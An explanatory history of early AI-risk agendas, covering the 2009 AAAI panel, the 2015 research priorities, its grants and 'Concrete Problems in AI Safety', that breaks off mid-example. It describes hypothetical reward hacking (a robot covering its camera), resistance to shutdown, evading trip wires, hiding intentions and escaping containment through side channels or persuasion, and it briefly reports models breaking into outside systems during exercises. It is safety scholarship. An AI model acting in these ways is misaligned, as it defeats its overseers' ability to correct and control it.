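# How early documents divided AI risk research into short-term and long-term agendas, 2015–2018

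## What was the argument about AI risk when these documents were written?

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers, government officials and a few non-profit organisations published a small number of widely read documents on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Several of them sorted those risks by time. Near-term risks came from AI systems that already existed or that people expected soon, and included lost jobs, invasions of privacy, biased decisions and self-driving car crashes. Long-term risks were those that much more capable machines might bring, above all that people might lose control of them.

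This history centres on five documents: a list of research priorities from 2015, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100 (2016), a set of White House reports (2016) and the Asilomar AI Principles (2017). The argument about AI risk was already under way when they were written, and AI researchers had been dividing it into shorter-term and longer-term parts since at least 2009.

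### The basic terms

Much of the progress that set off the debate came from machine learning. Programmers give a machine learning program many examples of a task, rather than writing out the rules, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit the examples. A program that learns to recognise faces this way is a specialised AI, a system for one kind of task. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks.

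Nobody had built a general AI when these documents appeared, and specialists thought the public often mistook specialised AI for general AI. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), for example, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone wrote that people assume software that can drive a car should also be able to fold clothes, although the two jobs need very different algorithms. Grosz and Stone, who led the committee and the panel behind the first AI100 report, still called general-purpose AI science fiction that year.

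Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known account of how it might arise. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn. This process is known as recursive self-improvement, and Good called a very fast version of it an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

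### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

For decades AI researchers left such ideas mostly to novelists and futurists. The first organised response from inside the field came from Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had known Good personally and was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers. Horvitz said in a New York Times article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that the field would eventually have to make some sort of statement because so many people had become worried about intelligent machines. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that Horvitz thought it useful to ask what researchers could do in advance about a bad outcome, even one they considered crazy or improbable.

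The resulting AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures had 25 members and was chaired by Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that might match or surpass human abilities, respond to fears about loss of human control, and address social, legal and ethical questions. After months of discussion by email and phone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

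*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, summarised the findings of three subgroups. The first, on "Pace, Concerns, Control", examined popular hopes and fears about the distant future. The second dealt with "Shorter-Term Challenges". The third considered ethics and law, including who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake and what happens when machines imitate feelings they do not have.

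The second group's time label may have been something of an afterthought. AAAI's own list of the groups gives its name as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", without mentioning the short term. The chairs also used the label loosely, applying it to some things that did not yet exist, as long as researchers could imagine them developing from current methods. Their shorter-term topics included better privacy tools, machines that can explain their reasoning, and malicious software that would learn about its victims and act against them in secret, which nobody had yet built as far as they knew.

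On the distant future, Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Khatchadourian lists some of the questions that the idea of an intelligence explosion left open: whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether a program can rewrite itself deeply without breaking, and whether better design can replace slow learning from experience.

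The panel nevertheless asked for more research. Members agreed that better ways of understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was. At the same time, the first subgroup proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". These recommendations are in some tension, because the panel wanted to reassure people about a probability that, by its own account, nobody had yet studied properly.

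The scepticism was not unanimous. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on long-term fears, said machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He later told Khatchadourian that it would be hubris to claim 99 per cent certainty of being safe for fifty years. Selman, by contrast, remembered the prevailing mood as being that the idea was interesting but academic, because it was not going to happen. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, left Asilomar wanting to speak out about a different issue, the vast amounts of personal data that companies and governments were collecting.

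The interim report is a summary by the two chairs and gives no vote count, so it is weak evidence of how many members held each view. The 2009 text described scepticism about the rise of superintelligence, but when Horvitz (2016) reviewed the findings in his slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, he described "differences" over it.

### Horvitz's memo for AI100

Horvitz thought that one meeting could not settle such questions, and in early 2014 he proposed that Stanford host a hundred-year study, with a new panel reporting every five years. Stanford agreed that June and launched the study, called AI100, in December. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that framed the project, lists 18 topics for future panels, including privacy, democracy, law, warfare, neuroscience, the philosophy of mind and "Loss of control of AI systems".

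Horvitz put loss of control directly after a topic called "Safety and autonomy" and did not sort the list by date. "Safety and autonomy" covers methods for specifying and checking how autonomous systems behave in situations their designers did not foresee. He noted that advances there would also bear on fears about losing control, so the same engineering could serve both purposes.

On loss of control itself, he asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. He left the answer open, since studies might show that the outcomes were not feasible or might guide precautions against them. He thought the anxieties deserved a response even if they were unwarranted.

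Horvitz expected the harm from delays in adopting useful AI, in hospitals for example, to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had raised about AI. He also proposed studying whether premature fear of losing control of AI might slow or stop valuable research.

### Bostrom's book and the alarm in the press

By the time Stanford announced the study, the public argument about AI risk had become much more prominent. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, had published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* earlier in 2014, and it became a best-seller.

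In Khatchadourian's account, Bostrom argued that a very capable system with even a harmless objective, such as winning a game, would find it useful to gain resources, improve its technology, and prevent people from turning it off. Intelligence alone would not make it care about human life. One of his illustrations is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. It found that it could win by fielding thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and when the organisers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent, but Bostrom asked what a much more capable system with the same indifference would do outside a game.

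Bostrom also suggested that engineers might find it trivial to get from a dull human mind to a brilliant one, compared with the work of reaching the dull one. Progress could therefore look slow and unalarming until just before machines became superintelligent. He worried that the "control problem", making sure that a superintelligent machine does what people want, would take longer to solve than the machine would take to build. If he was right, researchers had to begin long before the danger was visible, even if general AI was still remote.

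Famous readers spread the warning to a far larger audience. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also separated the worry "in the short term" that machines would destroy millions of jobs from the threat to human existence that Musk feared "in the longer term". The division was evidently familiar enough by then for a news story to use it without explanation.

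Many AI researchers were irritated. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". He told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement came down to "what time scale you are thinking about". He said that no responsible person expected anything like true AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists saw no reason why it would not arrive eventually. Bostrom had polled AI researchers, and the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Khatchadourian calls such surveys unscientific, but the dates are close to what Etzioni thought possible. Etzioni and Bostrom differed mainly over whether anyone could already do useful work on an event perhaps 35 years away.

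### Puerto Rico, January 2015

In early January 2015, about eighty people from both sides of this debate met in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 and led by the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hosted the meeting. The organisers barred journalists and allowed nobody to repeat a speaker's words without permission. Horvitz and Selman sat on the organising committee with the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

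The Future of Life Institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four main sessions, split evenly between the near and the distant future. One was on jobs and the economy, and another was on law and ethics for autonomous systems. The other two were on how and when people might create human-level AI, and on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction".

Selman spoke in that last session, alongside Bostrom and Musk. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had written programs for reasoning and planning, assuming that information about the world would somehow be supplied.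 Now that machines were starting to see and hear, all those older techniques could be used in real surroundings.

The cause was deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses large layered networks and needs a great deal of data and computing power. Khatchadourian gives a sense of the pace. In a standard test of identifying photographs, people made errors about 5 per cent of the time and Google's network 4.8 per cent. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would need at least twenty more years of basic research. Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs a month later. (Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.)

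Selman acknowledged that machines still had trouble with common sense and the deeper meaning of sentences, and that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. He doubted that they could copy the biologists of 1975, who had been able to contain dangerous experiments physically. A ban on lethal autonomous drones was conceivable, but the drones' face recognition and navigation also had ordinary uses. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems. His account of the change in mood is a personal impression without survey data, though few people were better placed to compare the two meetings.

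The conference led to an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, with a list of research priorities attached. Musk pledged ten million dollars for grants, and academics applied. But many of the researchers who were becoming interested in ethics cared most about privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that such problems would "swallow up" the longer-term ones, though he conceded that it might be useful to present everything as one continuum.

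In October 2015, Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz responded to the public alarm about AI in *Rise of Concerns About AI*. Both had served on the 2009 AAAI panel. They wanted computer scientists to study loss of control even if the danger seemed slight and "far in the future". They wrote that five near-term risks were more important: software bugs, cyberattacks, machines that carry out instructions too literally, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and economic disruption.

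Two of their own examples span both near-term and long-term risks. They illustrated literal-mindedness with a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and remarked that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on the same mistake. Economic disruption, the fifth near-term risk, appears again at the end of the article among the longer-term concerns.

### The five documents

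The people who wrote the five documents came from overlapping circles. Stone, who chaired the first AI100 study panel, and several of his colleagues had served on the 2009 AAAI panel. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", attended the Puerto Rico conference. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in 2015, presented its list as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. The documents differed in who funded or hosted the work, which readers they were meant to reach, and how they discussed time.

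| Date | Document | Author | Sponsor or home institution | Intended reader | Word for its horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities document | Russell and colleagues, with input from the Puerto Rico attendees | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, and scholars in economics, law and ethics | "Short-term" and "long-term" |
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, where the authors worked | Machine learning researchers | None; the authors wrote of "accidents" |
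| September 2016 | "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" | A study panel of 17 under Peter Stone | AI100, Stanford University | The general public, industry, policymakers and AI researchers | A fixed date, 2030, fifteen years ahead |
| October and December 2016 | White House reports on AI | National Science and Technology Council and White House staff | Executive Office of the President | Federal agencies and the public | "Long-term", for concerns about general AI |
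| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Attendees of a second conference, at Asilomar | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, companies and policymakers | "Longer-term issues" |

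## How did the 2015 research priorities document divide its list?

The earliest of the five documents is a list of research questions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote it with Daniel Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark. They circulated a draft in January 2015 and published the final version in *AI Magazine* that December.

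Russell and colleagues divide the list into short-term and long-term priorities but give no dates for either. They do not define the short term. They describe the long term by referring to some AI researchers' goal of building systems that learn "with human-like breadth" and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that some extra research is worth doing now if those researchers have more than a negligible chance of succeeding in the foreseeable future.

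The document therefore divides its list by how capable the AI systems are, and time matters only because very capable systems seemed further away. The labels "short-term" and "long-term" also refer to the systems rather than the research, and researchers could start on everything in both halves in 2015.

### The short-term half

The list begins with economics. Russell and colleagues wanted to know which jobs machines would take over and in what order, what would happen to wages, and whether the losses would fall along lines of race, class and gender. They listed remedies for economists to study, such as educational reform, public works, changes to the minimum wage and a basic income. They also distinguished unemployment from leisure. Research might show what allows people to do well when they don't need to work for a living, as was the case for ancient aristocrats and is for many citizens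 of Qatar today.

Under law and ethics, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asked about liability for self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, manufacturers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It also asked how a car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage, whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and what happens to privacy when software can interpret people's emails and camera footage.

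The rest of the short-term half is computer science, under four headings that correspond to different ways a system can fail.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal requirement ("Did I build the system right?"). Programmers had already verified some ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying AI is harder because a robot's designers know only part of the world it will move around in, while the designers of ordinary software know what kind of machine it will run on. Robot designers can sometimes avoid this problem by proving that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. If the robot also learns, its behaviour depends on data that the designers have not seen. The available guarantees for learning systems mostly cover simple cases and need impractically large numbers of examples.

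Validity is about whether the system's requirements were the right ones ("Did I build the right system?"). A typical proof shows that a system will meet its requirements if certain assumptions about its environment hold. The system can still cause harm if those assumptions are false, or if the requirements permit something nobody wants. No proof can rule out bad requirements, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check them against.

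Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system. Control means people can still step in once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). In the short-term half, control mostly concerns vehicles and weapons, including the problem of how a car should hand the driving back to a person.

### The long-term half

The long-term half repeats the four computer science headings, applied to very capable and general systems, but omits economics and law. The omission is odd, since a machine that outdid people at most mental work would presumably affect jobs more than anything the short-term half covers.

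Some of the short-term work also applies to the long term. For example, software without certain kinds of bug is useful in a car now and would be useful in a general AI later. But each heading also has problems that appear only in the long-term half of the list.

Under verification, the new problem is a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Suppose an AI system will switch to a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. It cannot check everything a more capable successor might do, so it has to argue more generally that the successor will act only after proving an action safe, and that whatever it does will therefore be safe. That argument works only if the successor's proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent one can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong,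 consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. The original system therefore cannot use this argument to prove that a successor with the same proof system is safe.

Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get round this, or whether other methods of checking would run into the same problem. Two projects that later won grants took opposite approaches. One, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, planned to build toy agents using partial solutions that existed only on paper. The other, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, aimed to do without such proofs. Its system would make small, reversible changes to itself, test them against experience and keep the ones that worked. This avoids the logical obstacle but gives up the guarantee that made proofs attractive.

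Under validity, the new problem is value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Engineers might write down rules for a self-driving car because its job is fairly narrow, but they could hardly do so for an agent that acts in many areas of life. Russell and colleagues asked readers to imagine a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, containing an entire body of law. Even translating the law literally into such a formula was far beyond anyone's abilities, and the result would work badly because lawmakers assume that people with ordinary human values will apply the law flexibly.

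The alternative is for the system to learn what people value. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses someone's behaviour to infer their likely aims. This is difficult because people often act against their own aims. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes a project on this problem by Owain Evans at Oxford. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose the best available action, but people procrastinate and plan worse routes than Google Maps does. Such an algorithm might infer that a procrastinator likes missing deadlines.

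Under long-term research, the security section covered danger from AI systems themselves as well as from outside attackers. Russell and colleagues suggested research on "containers", restricted environments for AI systems that might behave badly without restrictions. If a container for every kind of AI proved too difficult, engineers might design a particular system and its container together. Eleven years later, in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

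In the part on control, Russell and colleagues took up the problem Bostrom had described, that a capable system has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It has the same reason to stop them from giving it a different task or changing how it makes decisions. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist being turned off or changed in these ways, and Russell and colleagues thought designing one was tractable.

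The list also covers Bostrom's worry that a capable system would gather resources whatever its task. Possible remedies are to give the system goals of limited scope or to make it discount the future steeply, so that the distant benefits of gathering resources matter little to its choices. Russell and colleagues also proposed experiments on simple systems that show this behaviour, which researchers could run without a general AI.

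Russell and colleagues discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion at the very end. They quote the AAAI panel and Horvitz's memo for AI100 at length and add only a sentence or two of their own. They evidently took some care in presenting the most disputed part of the subject.

### From dirty floors to reward signals

One example in the short-term half comes from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dust container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best strategy is to keep dumping dirt on the floor and sucking it up again. This is a failure of validity, because the robot meets its requirement perfectly. Russell and colleagues propose asking for a clean floor instead of collected dirt.

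The document's long-term half describes a related failure in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to get a higher numerical reward. It predicts an effect like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A very capable agent might "manipulate or directly control" its reward signal.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner's designers take the advice and reward it for a clean floor. The robot needs a way to measure how clean the floor is, perhaps a camera. A more capable robot might learn that it gets a perfect score by covering the lens with a blank card. The designers could add a second camera, but they would still be rewarding the robot for what its cameras record.

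The robot with the card is more capable, but the two tricks also exploit different flaws. Dumping dirt exploits a badly chosen requirement, which a better requirement would fix, while covering the lens exploits the measuring equipment even though the designers asked for the right thing. Covering the lens also depends on whether the design lets the robot reach the camera. A fairly simple program with access to its own score might find a similar trick by chance, while a much more capable one without access might not.

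People are also less likely to notice, because an owner who relies on the camera will see a perfect score, whereas anyone in the room can see a robot dumping dirt on the floor and switch it off. If the robot is capable enough to foresee that someone may remove the card, the problem of control also arises.

None of this requires a machine that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, which is how Russell and colleagues described the long-term goal. A robot could learn to cover a lens long before it could write a novel or run a company. At least some of the long-term problems could therefore appear well before general AI.

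### Does the insurance argument work?

Russell and colleagues knew that many readers doubted general AI was coming, and replied that nobody could be very sure it was not. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". They argued that the probability of achieving general AI did not have to be high to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people insure their homes although fires are unlikely.

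A fair track record would include the sceptics who were right and the enthusiasts who were wrong, not just two embarrassing quotations. Still, the argument depends only on the weak claim that the chance is not negligible, and in 2015 even critics such as Etzioni accepted that general AI would probably arrive eventually.

The comparison with insurance is less secure. A homeowner insures against a fire, which is bad by definition. The probability that Russell and colleagues discuss is that researchers succeed in building general AI, which might turn out well. The argument also needs some chance that it would turn out badly without the research, and some chance that the research would help. Suppose that general AI arrives with probability *a*, that it causes a disaster with probability *h* if nobody does the research, and that the research would prevent a fraction *r* of such disasters. If a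 disaster would cost *L*, research costing *C* is worth paying for when

*a* × *h* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

With made-up values of 10 per cent for both *a* and *h*, one in a thousand for *r*, and a trillion dollars for *L*, the left-hand side comes to $10 million, the sum Musk pledged. So the research could be worth funding even if it had only a slight chance of helping.

But *r* could also be zero, because research carries no guarantee like the contract that obliges a home insurer to pay. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that added money to Musk's, wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that the greatest risk of its grant was that the research might not contribute anything useful to AI safety. It also saw some risk that work in this field would lead to counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected the opposite.

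The argument also doesn't explain why researchers should start now. A homeowner has to buy insurance before a fire, but if general AI is decades away, researchers could wait until they know what it will look like. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford won a grant to study this question. He explains in his summary on the Future of Life Institute page that more people can work on distant problems later, whereas work on near-term problems can only be done now. People are also better at answering questions about the near future. But theory and expertise take time to build, which favours an early start on distant problems.

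The overlap between the two halves of Russell and colleagues' list partly justifies the long-term research. Verified software and better-behaved learning programs would be worth having even if general AI never arrived. The overlap does not justify work on topics that make sense only for very capable systems, such as the Gödel obstacle. The case for that work depends on the chance that early theory will still apply to machines nobody has designed yet.

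### The open letter

The open letter that accompanied the list from Russell and colleagues does not divide research by time. In its text, "long-term" appears only in the name of the AAAI panel. Signatories agreed that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and that researchers could start on concrete problems immediately. People who cared only about faulty software in cars and people who feared human extinction could both sign it.

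Both kinds of people signed the letter. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in deep learning, signed alongside Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. Etzioni signed despite his remarks about a "Frankenstein complex". Tom Mitchell, who had left the 2009 Asilomar meeting more worried about personal data, also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligence.

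Russell and colleagues later wrote that more than 8,000 people had signed in support of the priorities in their article. This slightly overstates what people signed, since the letter presents the list only as examples of useful research. The signatures are good evidence that the field had come to see safety as a respectable subject, but we can't infer much from them about how many people cared about the long-term half of the list.

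The Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2016), counts 8,600 signatures. A separate letter that year, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, received more than 20,000. The broad statement brought together researchers who disagreed about much else, though it was evidently not the best way to collect the most signatures.

According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the breadth of agreement moved Musk to pay for a research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and he committed $10 million. CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to human survival, reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

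### Who got the money?

The Future of Life Institute based its call for proposals on the priorities document. About 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million, and 37 of them won grants. Musk contributed about $6 million to this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei was one of the advisers who helped it review the applications, and a year later he led the writing of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

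The institute's annual report gives a total of $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.7 million, and the institute's later archive gives $6.5 million. Based on their titles and summaries, the grants in the annual report divide roughly as follows.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level or more capable AI | 6 | $752,000 | Keeping superintelligence aligned with human interests; routes to building superintelligence |
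| Learning human values | 4 | $640,000 | Value alignment (Russell); inferring what people value (Evans) |
| Economics, law, weapons and professional ethics | 5 | $655,000 | Liability for autonomous systems; control over weapons; threats to the financial system |
| Other projects, mostly technical | 17 | $2,708,000 | Verification, failure detection, explaining a system's decisions |
| Strategic research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | Oxford and Cambridge, under Bostrom |
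| Conferences and education | 4 | $449,000 | A summit on AI and the future of work |

The largest group is technical work that could belong to either half of the list. Thomas Dietterich, for example, received $200,000 to develop systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate and respond by acting cautiously or asking a person for help. This ability would be useful in a self-driving car and perhaps essential in a general AI.

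Nearer problems did not crowd out the longer-term ones in this round, although Bostrom had feared they would. His own centre received the biggest grant by far, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the subject of the centre's host institute as the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. That grant and the six projects in the first row of the table account for about a third of the money. The economic and legal questions that open the short-term half received about a tenth, or slightly more if the conference on work is included.

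Deep learning, which had changed many researchers' minds about AI, was also somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy thought the size of the grants might be part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that a project costing $100,000 had a much better chance than one costing $250,000, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Some applicants had also been unsure what kinds of research were eligible.

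### Three versions of the list

The list exists in three versions, which its writers adjusted for different readers. The January draft by Russell and colleagues already has the two halves, the four repeated headings, the vacuum cleaner example and the insurance argument. It is eight pages long, excluding references.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a much longer version, has 27 pages before the references and is addressed to potential grant applicants. It is undated and draws heavily on work by MIRI and on Bostrom's book. The survey calls general AI and superintelligence "a very real possibility", whereas the shorter texts refer to a non-negligible probability. It compares people's power over chimpanzees with the power a superintelligence might have over people.

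Its long-term half is also far more specific. It expands the single paragraph on containers into several pages on software, hardware and psychology. Applicants could study whether a computer with no network connection might communicate through radio waves or tiny changes in its power supply. They could repeat an experiment in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. They could also look for ways to read a system's beliefs and goals from outside, in case it learned to appear harmless until its owners trusted it.

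The survey also covers goal stability, or whether an AI system would keep its original goals as it improved itself. Suppose programmers tell a system to get as many souls as possible into heaven. At first it might encourage people to go to church. If it then concluded that souls do not exist, its goal would no longer mean anything, and nobody knows what it would do next. The same could happen with any goal that depends on a mistaken belief about the world.

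The division into two halves is less strict in the longer text. Forecasting and policy have chapters of their own, outside both halves. Superintelligence also appears in the short-term half, in a discussion of which software bugs would be most dangerous if somebody started a superintelligence project "in the medium-term", a time frame the shorter texts don't include.

The *AI Magazine* article keeps the structure of the January draft and makes small changes to the content. The passage on weapons adds a question about whether oppressors and terrorists would favour them; Russell had helped launch the letter on autonomous weapons between the two versions. The draft ended with the hope that AI would remain "aligned with human interests". Russell and colleagues replaced that ending with a reply to people who had called their agenda "anti-AI". They "vigorously contest" the description and write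 that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the technology benefits society.

The reply is brief and mostly asserts its point. The article gives a better one earlier, citing a 1994 paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld argued that the public would reject autonomous systems unless there was a credible way to make them safe. On that view, the AI industry needs safety research if people are to accept its products. The short-term half of the list makes this easy to believe, because much of it is about getting cars and trading software to work properly.

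## Why did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" speak of accidents instead of time horizons?

In June 2016, seventeen months after the Puerto Rico conference, six machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper sorted safety problems by where in a system's design something goes wrong, rather than dividing them into short-term and long-term.

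"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited the 2015 list and thanked Daniel Dewey, one of the list's writers, for helpful discussions. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had a grant from the programme that grew out of the list. But the paper was for people who build machine learning systems, and it was meant to offer problems that were "ready for experimentation today".

### What counts as an accident?

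Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system produces harmful results the designer did not expect.

This excludes cases where a system does what its designer intended. A criminal who trains a program to break into websites has not had an accident, and neither has a company that succeeds in monitoring its staff with AI. Because the exclusion depends on the designer's intentions, it applies equally to a machine from 2016 and one from 2060.

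Within accidents, the paper distinguishes three ways for a design to fail:

- The designer may choose the wrong objective, which in machine learning is the formula that a system learns to maximise.
- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often, so the system has to guess from a small number of checked cases.
- The objective may be right, but the system does harm while it learns by trial and error, or because it learned from too little data or badly chosen data.

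Better learning would fix only some of these problems. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and a more capable system may cause more of it. More and better data helps when the problem is what the system has learned. The classification therefore gives some idea of how each problem will change as AI improves, although it contains no dates.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

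Amodei and colleagues use an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Two of them, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective.

A negative side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess could switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who would point out new messes. Russell and colleagues had split such tricks between the short-term and long-term halves of their list. Amodei and colleagues treat a robot that shuts its eyes and a robot that makes extra messes as two cases of the same problem, describing them in consecutive sentences.

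Some causes of reward hacking were already familiar in 2016. A designer who notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more might reward it for using bleach, and the robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. An advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks are no longer a good measure of which adverts are useful. Other causes seem closer to the scenarios in Bostrom's book. If a person supplies the reward, an agent with wide enough powers could coerce that person.

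One suggested defence is a trip wire. Designers leave a loophole in the system on purpose, watch it, and stop the agent if it exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and misbehave in some less obvious way.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when proper checks are too much work to do often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Its owner could spend hours inspecting an office to check the robot's work, but not after every training session, so designers rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes a simple experiment in which researchers would show a program its score in only 10 per cent of its attempts at balancing a pole, and see whether it still learned nearly as fast. They could then try the same with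 Atari games.

Safe exploration concerns the risks a system takes while it learns. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers often handle these risks with a few fixed rules, such as an automatic instruction for a robot helicopter to climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works if the engineers can list every danger in advance, which they could hardly do for a program that ran a power grid.

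The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system operates in conditions unlike those it learned from. A robot that learned to clean on a factory floor might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Some of the six researchers had seen this problem in their own work on speech recognition, where systems that had learned from clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers.

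### A box, a vase and a colleague

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to prevent side effects. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it spends moving. The direct route takes three seconds and knocks over a vase, while going round the vase takes five seconds. The direct route scores 7 and the detour scores 5, so a robot that has learned to maximise its score will break the vase. It would do so even if the detour scored only slightly less than the direct route.

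The designer could take off 20 points for a broken vase, but that would protect only the vase, not the walls, the electrical sockets or anything else the designer forgot to mention.

A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the room. Suppose the robot loses 4 points for each object that is not as it was at the start. It then loses 4 points for moving the box on either route, and another 4 for the vase on the direct route. The detour now scores 1, the direct route −1, and leaving the box alone 0, so the penalty appears to work.

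Then a colleague comes in and takes a book from a shelf. The penalty also covers the missing book, because the formula counts any change from the room's original state, whoever made it. Suppose the robot can block the colleague's way by moving for two more seconds.

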